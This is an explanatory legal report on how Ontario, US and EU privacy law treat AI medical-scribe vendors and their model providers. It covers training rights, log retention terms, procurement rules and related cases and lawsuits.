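The US health department published a revised Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026, and it takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the congressional watchdog. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) lists the main changes as a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records, free transfers to health apps, online fee schedules and more sharing with social services. None of these concerns a vendor's own use of records. The older wording had also been stable, as a copy of the regulation that CustomsMobile checked in February 2026 has the same definition of aggregation and the same general limits on business associates as the 2019 edition.

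In June 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down most of a 2024 rule that limited the use of health records to investigate people for seeking reproductive care, according to HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule Final Rule to Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy*. The ruling doesn't affect whether a vendor may train on transcripts.

A proposed update to the separate Security Rule bears more directly on AI. According to CCSB's *HIPAA Update* (2026), it would state explicitly that HIPAA protects electronic patient information in training data and prediction models, and would require organizations to keep an inventory of their AI software. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reports that the department has postponed the final version to July 2027. Even if adopted unchanged, the update would mostly determine how vendors must protect training data, not whether they may train models on patient information.

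### The processor under the GDPR

The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides the purposes and means of handling personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A clinic that buys a scribe is normally the controller, the vendor is its processor, and the model provider is a sub-processor.

Article 28 requires a binding written contract, which may be electronic. The processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions, unless European or national law requires otherwise. If the processor thinks an instruction breaks data protection law, it must tell the controller immediately. It must also submit to audits and help the controller respond when patients exercise their rights.

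The processor can't hire a sub-processor without the controller's written authorization. The authorization can be general, but the processor must then tell the controller about any planned change of sub-processor and give it a chance to object. A vendor must therefore tell the clinic before switching model providers. The sub-processor must accept the same data protection obligations as the vendor, and the vendor remains fully liable to the clinic for the sub-processor's failures.

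At the end of the service, the controller chooses whether the processor deletes the data or returns it, and the processor must delete any remaining copies unless the law requires it to keep them. Unlike the American regulation, Article 28 has no exception for cases where deletion isn't feasible. A vendor that fine-tunes a model for one European clinic should work out beforehand how it will delete the model.

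Under guidelines finalized in 2021 by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, a processor may still choose practical details, such as which software to use. The controller must decide the essential ones, including whose data the processor handles, how long it handles the data and who receives it. A vendor may therefore pick its own speech-recognition program, but the clinic should decide how long the vendor keeps the recordings. The vendor can propose thirty days in its standard terms as long as the clinic genuinely approves them.

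### When a processor becomes a controller

Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the GDPR by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. A scribe vendor that uses transcripts to train its own product is a controller for the training and can remain a processor for the notes. Ontario's Act has no equivalent provision, so the argument that a vendor stops being an agent when it trains for itself has to rest on the Act's definition of "agent".

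A vendor that becomes a controller needs its own legal basis and must tell patients what it is doing. Companies often justify AI training by their "legitimate interests", but that isn't enough for health data, which must also meet a condition in Article 9, such as explicit consent or scientific research under a law with suitable safeguards. Breaches of the basic principles can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €10 million or 2% for breaches of a processor's ordinary duties.

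France's regulator, the CNIL, said in 2022 that a controller may let its processor reuse data if the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The controller must assess compatibility for the particular reuse, authorize it in writing and inform the people concerned. A blanket clause that lets a vendor "improve its services" doesn't meet these conditions. Even with the controller's permission, the processor becomes a controller for the reuse, with all of a controller's duties.

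European and British authorities have since applied the same approach to AI:

- The CNIL's guidance on AI development, from 2024, treats a company that builds a system on its own initiative, with data it chose for itself, as a controller. A company that builds one to a client's instructions can be a processor.
- Britain's Information Commissioner's Office suggested in a 2024 consultation that the developer of a closed generative model and the organization deploying it would often be joint controllers, because both influence the processing.
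- The European Data Protection Board advised in October 2024 that controllers should have the identity of every processor and sub-processor readily available.
- The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the Union's own institutions, found in March 2024 that the European Commission's licence for Microsoft 365 didn't specify clearly enough which data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes. The Commission later corrected this.

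The British suggestion goes furthest, since it could make a model provider a joint controller even if the provider never trains on the clinic's data. But it was a consultation position about generative AI in general. A provider that follows a clinic's instructions under a dedicated health care contract has a good argument that it is still a processor.

### The five practices side by side

| Practice | Ontario agent | HIPAA business associate | GDPR processor |
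|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Process and delete | Fits, because the vendor handles the visit only to produce the clinic's record. | Fits, because writing up the visit is a service to the clinic. | Fits, because the vendor follows the clinic's instructions and keeps nothing. |
| 2. Keep logs for a fixed period | Fits for tracing faults with the clinic's permission, but is doubtful for policing misuse, which mostly protects the provider. | Fits if the contract permits it, since necessary misuse checks can count as the vendor's administration. | Fits if the clinic approves the purpose and period, but a vendor that keeps logs for its own ends is a controller. |
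| 3. Fine-tune for one clinic | Fits if the clinic could lawfully do it and the vendor uses the weights only for that clinic. | Fits if the contract permits it, because improving the clinic's own quality is part of its operations. | Fits if the clinic orders the training, has a legal basis for it and can have the weights deleted. |
| 4. Fine-tune a shared model | Probably doesn't fit, because the vendor is building its own product. | Probably doesn't fit, because aggregation covers analyses for the contributing clinics and not a product for sale. | Doesn't fit if the vendor decides to build the model, because that makes it a controller. |
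| 5. De-identify, then train | Fits while the vendor de-identifies for the clinic's purposes, and the Act mostly stops applying afterwards. | Fits if the contract authorizes de-identification, and the vendor may then train for itself. | Fits while the vendor anonymizes on instructions, but one that does so for its own use is a controller for that step. |

The fifth row assumes that the de-identification works. Under the GDPR, data is anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. Data that connects to a person through a code or a separate key remains personal data, at least for whoever holds the key. A scribe vendor that keeps the original recordings would have trouble meeting this standard.

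### Moving a contract across the border

An American clinic could sign a contract that lets a U.S. vendor use customer data for the vendor's proper management and administration, aggregate it with other customers' data, and de-identify it for any lawful purpose. If an Ontario clinic signed the same contract, each permission would raise legal problems.

Section 17 has no exception for an agent's own administration. Some administrative uses would still be lawful because they are necessary to the service, such as checking a transcript after the clinic reports an error. Others, such as using transcripts to plan new products, would be for the vendor's own purposes. No exception would cover the aggregation clause. The de-identification clause is the most likely to be lawful, provided the clinic knowingly agreed to it and the clinic's public statement covers the practice.

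Arrangements that are valid in Ontario can also fail to meet American requirements. An Ontario custodian can authorize an agent without a written agreement, but an American clinic would break HIPAA if it sent recordings to a vendor under an agreement made only by phone. Even a signed Ontario agreement might lack terms that HIPAA requires, such as the clinic's right to end the contract after a material violation.

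Consent rules also differ. An Ontario patient can expressly consent out loud to a disclosure for training, but American law generally requires a signed written authorization. If the vendor gives the clinic a discount in return for the records, the American rules on selling patient information probably apply as well. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a sale to include disclosures for which the covered entity indirectly receives remuneration from the recipient. It exempts work a vendor does for the clinic as a business associate, but only where the clinic pays the vendor. Ontario's cap on fees doesn't mention discounts.

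An Ontario contract that doesn't cover new subcontractors may also fail to comply with the GDPR, which requires the vendor to notify the clinic of them and give it a chance to object.

### Is the American role looser?

As written, American law gives a business associate more freedom than Ontario law gives an agent. A business associate may use patient information for its own administration and combine records from several customers, so it can lawfully do some things that would put an Ontario agent in breach. The de-identification rule probably matters more to AI vendors than either of these exceptions. An American clinic also carries less of the risk than an Ontario custodian, which remains responsible for information its agents handle. The clinic is mainly liable for a vendor's violations if it knew of a pattern of violations and failed to act, or if the vendor was its agent under federal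 law.

But the exceptions for administration and aggregation apply only if the contract permits them. If a clinic strikes out the clauses that do, its vendor is about as restricted as an Ontario agent. Large hospital systems can insist on this change, but a two-doctor practice will probably get the vendor's standard form. The required contract terms and the rules for subcontractors are also stricter than anything Ontario prescribes for agents in general.

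The exceptions also do little for a vendor that wants to train a commercial product on identifiable records. Under HIPAA, the training would have to be something the clinic could do itself, necessary administration, or aggregation for the contributing clinics. A product for general sale fits none of these well. Calling the training "research" wouldn't keep the vendor a business associate, because HHS explains that a researcher who receives records for research isn't one. Under Ontario's Act, the vendor isn't an agent when it trains, because it is acting for its own purposes. The GDPR is the most direct of the three, since it makes the vendor a controller.

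The best objection is that ordinary maintenance also benefits the vendor and its other customers. Suppose an AI scribe confuses two similar drug names at several clinics, and an engineer reads six transcripts to find out why. Reading them is part of the service in all three systems, even though clinics that never reported the error also get the correction. If the engineer then adds the transcripts to the training set for the shared model, the vendor keeps using those patients' visits after it has found the fault. The vendor could usually avoid this problem by training on invented dialogues that contain the two drug names.

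## What vendors' contracts and product terms allow

A clinic that buys an AI scribe signs a contract with the vendor. The vendor has a separate contract with its model provider, usually on the provider's standard terms, and the clinic isn't a party to it. Both contracts are relevant to whether the companies can be the clinic's agents, because a company that reserves the right to use records for its own purposes isn't working only for the clinic. The contracts are evidence of what each company has promised, but not of whether it keeps those promises.

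### Training and logs at the model providers

The large model providers do not train on business customers' data by default. OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. Anthropic promises in *API and data retention* never to train on retained data without the customer's express permission. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* and Microsoft's privacy terms for its AI platform contain similar commitments.

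The customer in these terms is the scribe vendor, not the clinic, so the vendor could opt in to training without the model provider breaking its promise. Similarly, Microsoft promises that a fine-tuned model is available only to the customer whose data produced it, but that customer may be a vendor that serves hundreds of clinics. The vendor could pool all the clinics' transcripts in one model without breaking its agreement with Microsoft, so a clinic has to rely on the statute and its own contract to prevent this.

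Providers differ more on logging. Amazon sells access to several companies' models through Bedrock, where retention rules depend on the model (AWS, *Data retention*).

| Company | What it keeps by default | What its zero-retention option leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Logs of most requests, up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires | Fine-tuning, batch jobs, stored files and stored conversations |
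| Anthropic | API inputs and outputs, up to 30 days; flagged content, up to 2 years | Its newest models, batch jobs and stored files |
| Google Cloud (its own models) | Cached data, up to 24 hours; flagged prompts, up to 90 days for customers on its online terms | Answers that draw on Google Search or Google Maps |
| Microsoft | Samples of traffic that its software finds suspicious | Files and message histories that the customer's software stores |
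| AWS | Anything from nothing to 30 days of all traffic, depending on the model | Models whose makers require retention |

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* states that data is automatically deleted within 30 days, while Anthropic's technical documentation describes conversation content as not retained by default, except for its newest models. A vendor relying on these pages should assume retention for up to 30 days unless its own agreement is more specific.

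Google Cloud may log suspicious prompts from customers who accepted its online terms, but by default it exempts those with a negotiated master agreement. A small scribe company that signed up online could therefore expose its patients' data to more logging than a hospital chain that negotiated its contract.

The providers keep logs for sensible reasons of their own, and they are fairly open about them. OpenAI says its logs are necessary to enforce its usage policies and limit harmful uses of AI. Anthropic explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works.

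Ontario's rules require this logging to be necessary to the service. That is hard for OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to argue, because they all let approved customers switch off some or all of it. Anthropic has a better argument for its newest models, because it requires 30 days of retention on every platform that offers them, though it authorizes some exceptions. By default, none of its staff can read the retained conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter.

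### What zero retention excludes

Zero data retention means that the provider doesn't store prompts or responses after it returns the answer. It usually isn't the default. OpenAI requires customers to get approval first and accept extra conditions. Anthropic enables it for one organization at a time, so a vendor that opens a second account for a new product has to ask again. AWS lets customers set it themselves, and Bedrock then refuses requests to any model that requires retention.

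A vendor with a zero-retention arrangement can still leave copies of data with the model provider by using a feature the arrangement doesn't cover. Batch processing is a likely example, since a scribe company might save money by summarizing a day's visits overnight. Anthropic keeps batch data for 29 days, and its API doesn't block zero-retention customers from using the feature. The arrangement also doesn't cover Anthropic's web-based playground, where an engineer might paste a faulty transcript to see what went wrong. OpenAI doesn't offer zero retention for fine-tuning, so if a clinic has a model fine-tuned there on its own notes, the training files stay until the customer deletes them.

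Turning off response storage does not guarantee zero retention. Several of these services let developers turn it off by setting the "store" option to false. AWS warns that some models may still keep the data for safety review, where the customer can't retrieve it. Google Cloud gives a similar warning about the OpenAI models it resells, and adds that a zero-retention approval from OpenAI doesn't carry over to Google's platform. A vendor that moves the same model from one cloud to another has to apply again, and Google logs prompts and responses for up to 30 days until the vendor gets approval.

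Zero retention also has exceptions that the customer can't remove. Anthropic may keep, for up to two years, content that its software flags, and may keep data where the law requires. OpenAI may, after written notice to the vendor, make particular models ineligible for that vendor's zero retention if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

### Health agreements

OpenAI offers a Business Associate and Healthcare Addendum, and Anthropic offers a business associate agreement that eligible customers can accept online. Both are designed for American health privacy law. A signed agreement helps an Ontario vendor argue that the provider is supplying a service to health care customers, because it shows that the provider expects patient information and accepts duties towards it. The provider may still not have accepted the limits in PHIPA.

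Vendors can still keep data under these agreements, so a clinic can't assume that a "HIPAA-ready" product deletes its transcripts. Anthropic presents its HIPAA arrangement as an alternative to zero retention, with encryption, access controls and audit logs in place of immediate deletion. OpenAI also lets customers with its health addendum process patient information in certain configurations that retain data.

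The agreements are narrow in other ways. Anthropic's covers only the organization that accepted it and generally leaves out beta features. It also doesn't cover Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google's platform, where the customer must rely on the cloud company's own compliance terms. Anthropic's API rejects most HIPAA customers' requests that use an ineligible feature, but it lets zero-retention customers proceed. For a small vendor with an inexperienced engineer, the rejection may be the more useful protection.

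### Terms that changed within months

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's retention rule for its newest models applied even to organizations that had arranged zero retention. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), Amazon's customers could use Claude Fable 5 only if they agreed to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days, with human review. For all earlier models on Bedrock, the data had stayed with Amazon.

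Amazon has since changed this. AWS now keeps the data itself, does any human review itself and shares nothing with model providers. Customers who chose the old setting can leave it in place, but AWS now handles their data as it does under the new setting. A scribe vendor that used the model throughout would have been sending transcripts to Anthropic in June but would have stopped by December, probably without any clinic's contract changing. The European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists another scheduled change. Customers in one safeguards program have zero retention for two of these models until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days.

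The published terms also conflict. Google Cloud requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in the cloud company's environment. The two statements may concern different versions of the service, because Anthropic manages one version of Claude on Google Cloud and Google manages another. A clinic's lawyer would need the vendor's signed agreement and the name of the version to know which statement applies.

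### What scribe vendors and public programs promise

Scribe vendors make broader promises than model providers. Heidi, whose scribe is on Ontario's approved list, states that it stores all data in Canada and never uses it for secondary purposes such as model training or commercialization. That is close to what an agent should promise, but the statement doesn't specify whether "data" includes transcripts that Heidi has de-identified. De-identification is the usual way a vendor could reuse records without breaking such a promise. A clinic should ask for the same sentence in its contract, with the words "including de-identified information" added.

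Autochart.ai, a scribe from the Canadian company Aya Health Technologies, hosts its data on Canadian Microsoft servers, according to Supply Ontario's vendor profiles. If a customer chooses what Microsoft calls a "global" deployment of an AI model, Microsoft stores data in the chosen geography but may process prompts anywhere it runs the model. The profile doesn't show whether Autochart.ai uses this arrangement or whose language model writes its notes. OpenAI's own service similarly offers storage in Canada but not processing.

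Ontario's approved-vendor arrangement is stricter than either company's marketing. Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123* sets out requirements that include the following:

- Vendors may not use patient information to train or improve their models, even if it is de-identified.
- The only exception is use solely for the benefit of the clinician who uses the scribe, and the vendor must remove identifying details first.
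- Vendors must store and process health information in Canada, unless they notify the buyer and user, and the foreign location meets equal or higher security standards.
- Vendors should destroy the summary note and related personal information once the clinician has reviewed the note and uploaded it to the chart.

The training rule is stricter than PHIPA, which lets a custodian have its records de-identified and then sold. The rule also restricts fine-tuning for a single clinic. A model that learns one doctor's style fits the exception, but a model trained on the notes of six doctors in a practice benefits all six, and the exception refers to "the clinician using it". Vendors that want to improve their products have to use other data, such as invented conversations. Yet the Auditor General of Ontario reports that the bid evaluation also considered whether vendors continuously improved the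 accuracy of their notes.

A vendor that sends transcripts directly to OpenAI would need the location exception, because the processing happens outside Canada. The exception also requires the vendor to tell clinics that their public privacy policies must mention the processing outside Canada.

Canada Health Infoway selected nine vendors for its national program on criteria that included privacy and cybersecurity. The program drew on Ontario's work, and eight of the nine vendors are also on Ontario's list. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a think tank, says the program's target is 10,000 clinicians, roughly a fifth of the primary care market. A clinic that keeps its scribe after the funded year should check whether the renewal has the same terms.

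The Ontario requirements matter mostly because they spare clinics from negotiating. OntarioMD, which helps the province's doctors adopt digital tools, reports that feedback from bodies including the Ontario Medical Association and the Canadian Medical Protective Association helped align the requirements and contracts with doctors' legal duties. Supply Ontario gave bidders up to 53 of 530 points for accepting its standard contract unchanged. The 20 vendors it had approved by the time of the audit averaged 47 of those 53 points, so few of them are likely to have demanded major changes.

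Enforcement was weaker. The bidding rules called for security certifications, which most of the 20 vendors failed to supply, and for risk and privacy assessments, which the Auditor General found five vendors hadn't submitted. All 20 declared that they had the documents. When vendors did submit SOC 2 reports, evaluators checked whether the reports arrived on time and noted exceptions, but not whether they covered risks specific to AI. Supply Ontario has since required a yearly SOC 2 report in all its current scribe contracts. Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* gives another reason to doubt vendors' declarations. It reports that investigative journalists found one approved vendor had used testimonials from doctors who don't exist.

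The arrangement is optional, too. A clinic can buy any scribe it likes, including one whose terms allow training.

### Clauses that keep a vendor in the agent's role

A clinic outside these programs has to find the same protections in the vendor's own standard contract. The Ontario Medical Association suggests a clause that lets the vendor use personal health information only as required to provide the service. This limit is the closest match to the definition of an agent, and the clinic can point to it if the commissioner asks what the clinic authorized. But if the contract defines the service to include "product improvement", the limit has little effect, at least as a matter of contract.

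Even if a contract limits the purposes for which a vendor can use patient information, a separate ban on training is worth having because it avoids arguments over whether training is "required". The ban should explicitly cover fine-tuning, de-identified data and corrections to draft notes, since a vendor might not think of a doctor's edits as patient information. It should also forbid the vendor from opting in to training by its model provider. A clinic that discovers a breach of the ban can claim damages or leave, but it can't undo any training already done on its patients' visits.

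The Ontario Medical Association's second suggestion is that the vendor promise not to disclose health information to anyone but the physician. Most vendors that use an outside model provider could sign this honestly only if sending the transcript to the provider isn't a disclosure. That depends on the provider's legal role, which is unsettled. A clearer clause would name the model provider and the cloud platform, state how long each keeps data and for what purpose, and require the vendor to bind both to the clinic's limits.

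A small vendor's promises are least reliable when they depend on its model provider, because it has little bargaining power with OpenAI or Amazon, just as a two-doctor clinic has little with the vendor. It can't impose limits that aren't in the provider's standard terms. It can promise only what those terms allow it to deliver, choose a provider and settings that match its promises, and tell the clinic before the provider or settings change. A clause requiring 30 days' notice of a new model or retention rule would have been useful in June 2026, although a vendor that got less notice itself couldn't have complied.

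Contracts often require a certificate of deletion when the service ends. This signed statement creates liability if it's false, but it doesn't let the clinic see an overlooked backup or the provider's logs. Better evidence exists for part of the chain. Microsoft's approved customers can check whether storage for abuse monitoring is off, and AWS customers can query the retention mode in force for an account or a model. A clinic could ask its vendor for a dated copy of the result every few months. The copy would show the setting for that account on that day, but it wouldn't cover other accounts the clinic doesn't know about.

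Aird & Berlis' *The Rise of AI Scribes* advises clinics to settle what happens to personal information and de-identified information derived from it if the vendor goes bankrupt, merges or is bought. A buyer may want the vendor mainly for its data. If the contract lets the vendor keep de-identified transcripts, the clinic may have no say over who owns them next.

Audit rights are mostly a deterrent. A hospital might send an inspector to a vendor's office, but a family practice won't, and neither is likely to have any right to inspect the model provider. The realistic substitute is a yearly outside report on the vendor, read by someone who checks whether it covers the AI system. Even a good report on the vendor contains little about how the provider handles logs. The custodian would need the provider's own report, which the vendor may not be free to share.

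Breach notices also pass through the vendor. The provider notifies the vendor, which works out which clinics are affected and notifies them. If each has 72 hours, six days could pass before a clinic can start telling patients. The contract should also define a breach. If a provider's employee opens a flagged transcript under the provider's own policy, the provider will not report it because its terms allow the access, but the clinic might well consider it an unauthorized use.

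### When the vendor keeps nothing but the model provider keeps logs

Suppose the scribe company sincerely promises "no retention" in its contract with the family clinic. Its servers delete the recording, transcript and draft as soon as the doctor signs the note. The company uses OpenAI's API on the default settings for both speech recognition and drafting.

When the woman with the cough comes in on 2 March, the vendor sends the recording to OpenAI's transcription service, which keeps no abuse log and no stored copy. The vendor then sends the transcript to OpenAI's text service, which drafts the note. That service keeps a log for up to 30 days, which may contain both the prompt and the response. By the evening the vendor has nothing, but OpenAI may have a transcript of the whole conversation, including the husband's remark about his job, until 1 April.

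The log is always full. If the clinic records *r* visits a day and the provider keeps each transcript for a period containing *d* working days, the number on file at any time is

*n* = *r* × *d*

A clinic with 25 visits a day produces 525 transcripts over the 21 working days in the period, and 400 such clinics produce 210,000. Although their vendor promised no retention, it has arranged for another company to hold these transcripts in a rolling archive larger than most clinics' own.

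The misunderstanding can be honest, since the vendor was describing its own servers and the clinic thought the promise also covered the model provider. But it weakens the clinic's legal position. If the vendor is the clinic's agent and "no retention" was a condition of its authority, the vendor probably broke that condition by sending transcripts to a company that stores them. If the vendor is an electronic service provider, the clinic's protection depends on whether the model provider agreed to the same restrictions on use, and a provider that keeps logs to enforce its own policies hasn't clearly done so. The clinic has also told its patients something untrue about where their words go, which undermines any consent they gave on that basis.

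The vendor could apply to OpenAI for zero retention. It would then have to check that the approval covers the scribe's project, because OpenAI lets customers switch the control off for individual projects. It could instead run a downloadable model on its own machines. Third, it could correct its promise by disclosing the provider's 30-day log and the log's purpose in the contract, and let the clinic decide whether to accept the log and tell patients. This is the cheapest option and may be reasonable for a log that few people can open, though it would still be legally unclear whose purposes the log serves.

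A vendor that gets zero retention can lose it by upgrading to a newer model. For example, a vendor might use an older Claude model from Anthropic with zero retention, and its engineers might want to switch to Claude Fable 5.2 because it writes better notes. Unless Anthropic has authorized an exception, someone at the vendor has to turn on 30-day retention for the workspace and accept the terms in a dialog box. Unless the clinic's contract requires notice or approval of a model change, the clinic isn't told that the zero-retention promise it relied on has lapsed.

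The vendor also could not truthfully promise "no retention" without qualification while it used Anthropic's standard zero-retention arrangement, which has an exception for flagged content. Medical conversations cover overdoses, infections and violence, so software that looks for dangerous requests could occasionally flag one by mistake. An accurate clause would commit the vendor to keeping nothing itself and name the provider's exceptions and the longest each allows data to be kept. It would also require the vendor to pass on any notice that the provider has kept a clinic's data, though this helps only if the provider sends such notices.

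## Disputes and breaches involving vendors that held patient records

People usually learn whether a vendor kept its promises about patient records only through a complaint, a breach or a lawsuit. Few regulators or judges have had to decide whether an AI company was a custodian's agent as Ontario defines the term, but British and American authorities have decided closely related questions. Ontario's commissioner has also dealt with an AI tool that recorded a discussion of patients without the hospital's permission.

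### Royal Free and DeepMind

In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a British hospital group, began sending partial records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, Google's AI company. DeepMind was developing Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors to signs of acute kidney injury. The app applied a standard NHS formula to blood tests and did not use machine learning. The trust wanted to test the app's safety before doctors relied on it. Formally, the trust was the controller and DeepMind its processor. *New Scientist* reported in 2016 how much data DeepMind was receiving, and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office investigated.

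In July 2017 the office concluded that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. It found that patients would not have expected the hospital to use their records to test an app, and that the trust had not shown it needed so many records for the test. The trust had treated the testing as part of patients' care, for which it could rely on implied consent. Fiona Caldicott, then the health service's official adviser on confidentiality, disagreed because the purpose was to test software, not to treat anyone. The office didn't fine the trust. It required an undertaking to find a proper legal basis for future tests, assess the privacy risks and commission an outside audit, and in 2019 it reported no further concerns.

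The office accepted that DeepMind was a processor and addressed its findings to the hospital. Julia Powles, a legal scholar, and Hal Hodson, the journalist who had broken the story, argued in a 2017 article that DeepMind had too much say in the project to be a processor. But the hospital was at fault even if DeepMind only followed its instructions. An Ontario hospital would face a similar problem, since section 17 of PHIPA lets it authorize an agent to do only what it could lawfully do itself. It might have a better argument than the Royal Free did, because PHIPA allows hospitals to use records without consent to improve the quality of care, but it would still have to explain why it needed 1.6 million records.

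Andrew Prismall, a patient, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone whose records the trust had sent. The High Court threw out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024. He needed every member of the group to have a viable claim, and some of the records revealed very little.

### Google and the University of Chicago

The University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google several years of adult patients' records for research on predicting events such as readmission to hospital. The university removed names and other direct identifiers but left in dates of service and free-text notes. Google received the data as a research partner, not as a business associate, under an agreement that forbade it to identify anyone. The university got a licence to use the resulting models.

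Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued both organizations in 2019. He feared that Google could use its data about people's phones and locations to work out whose hospital stay a record described. A federal judge dismissed *Dinerstein v. Google* in 2020, although she accepted that the licence could count as payment for the records, and American law restricts such payments. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the dismissal in July 2023 because Dinerstein lacked standing, meaning he had not shown a concrete injury. He had not alleged that Google had tried to identify him, and the judges considered the risk of that too speculative.

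The appeal judges therefore gave little weight to Google's ability to identify patients, but they did not rule that the arrangement was proper. Google's freedom to use the records depended on their de-identification, as the buyer's did in PHIPA Decision 175, and neither had to be anyone's agent. An Ontario regulator wouldn't have to wait for someone to try to identify patients, because PHIPA's definition of de-identifying depends on what someone could foreseeably do with other information, and Google has more such information than almost anyone.

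### Two breaches at Ontario hospitals

On 23 September 2024, physicians at an Ontario hospital met by video to discuss patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, a commercial transcription tool, joined the meeting and recorded it without notice. A physician who had left the hospital in June 2023 was still on the invitation list under his personal email address, and the tool found the meeting in his calendar after he installed it on his own device. It then emailed the people on the list a summary and access to the transcript. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, reports that there were 65 recipients and that the transcript included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients.

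The hospital blocked such tools on its network, changed its training and notified the patients or their representatives where it could. It asked recipients to delete the email, and 53 confirmed that they had done so or had never received it. It also told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he didn't respond. The commissioner's office said that the hospital, as the custodian, should have asked Otter.ai itself, and recommended that the hospital's privacy staff contact the company directly and immediately in any similar case. It also recommended an audit of how the hospital removes departing staff from its systems, and a virtual lobby so that the host has to admit each participant.

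Otter.ai was not the hospital's agent, because the hospital hadn't authorized the tool and the physician no longer had any authority to pass on to it. Scassa describes Otter.ai as the physician's AI agent, but only in the software industry's sense of the term. The hospital still had to pursue the data, but with no contract or other relationship with the company holding it, the hospital could do little more than ask.

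The commissioner's office made no finding about whether Otter.ai trained on the recording. *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* (Ruehr) describes litigation in the United States claiming that Otter.ai trained its tool on users' conversations. Federal judge Eumi Lee has refused to dismiss wiretapping claims against the company, according to Dinzeo (2026) in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*.

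The other breach hit TransForm, the agent of the five hospitals in PHIPA Decision 284. In October 2023, attackers stole and published the information of hundreds of thousands of patients. *Hospital cyberattack investigation complete, no formal review needed* (Dissent, 2025) reports that the commissioner's investigator found the hospitals' response adequate but found that they had not notified patients as the law requires. Although the attackers got in through the agent, the hospitals still had the duty to notify patients, as would a clinic whose AI vendor is its agent.

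### The order that stopped OpenAI from deleting

A court can also force a model provider to keep records. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts and API customers without a zero-retention arrangement. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but the district judge upheld the order in June.

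The parties later agreed to end the arrangement, and OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs generally stopped on 26 September 2025. The company kept the logs it had already saved, under restricted access, for use in the lawsuit. Because OpenAI normally deleted API logs after 30 days, the order covered conversations from as early as mid-April. If a scribe vendor had sent OpenAI a visit transcript on 2 June, for example, the log would normally have been deleted by 2 July. The order required OpenAI to save it, and the end of the order did not mean that anyone would delete it.

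The retention served neither the clinic's purposes nor a commercial plan of OpenAI's. An agent may retain information only when its duties require it, and a dispute over newspaper articles has nothing to do with writing a clinical note. It would be harsh to conclude that a provider stops being an agent because it obeys a judge. But if a clinic had made deletion within 30 days a condition, that condition wasn't met, and anything the clinic had told patients about deletion was wrong for those months. Vendors with zero retention avoided the problem because OpenAI had no log of their data to preserve.

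### American suits over recorded visits

Patients in several states have sued over AI scribes, and many of the complaints concern Abridge, a Pittsburgh scribe vendor. Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, in November 2025. He learned of the recording when he read his notes from a July appointment, according to Becker's (*Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*). *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that he and the plaintiff in another California case, *Stewart v. Kurien*, allege that the tool wrote a false statement of their consent into the notes. ArcaMax reports that Saucedo's suit cites damages of $5,000 per violation.

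Three patients of Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other California health systems, sued in federal court in April 2026. *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed by their law firm, Potter Handy, doesn't name Abridge as a defendant, but it alleges that Abridge's servers processed the recordings and that the handling of those recordings "may involve" troubleshooting, quality assurance and model improvement. The patients make this claim "upon information and belief", a phrase American lawyers use when they lack direct evidence.

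A November 2026 suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio is more definite. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin) reports allegations that Abridge used recordings of children's visits to improve its products and that the hospital failed to get proper consent from parents. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reported the same month on another proposed class action, which relies on Pennsylvania's wiretap law. All of these cases are at an early stage, and no judge appears to have ruled on Abridge's role in any of them.

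Some of the claims could succeed without such a ruling. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before it is recorded, so a hospital that secretly recorded patients could lose even if Abridge only wrote notes. The vendor's role matters more under the state's medical confidentiality law. The Sutter and MemorialCare patients argue that the hospitals "disclosed" their information by letting Abridge's platform process it. Ontario's law treats a transfer to an agent as a use rather than a disclosure.

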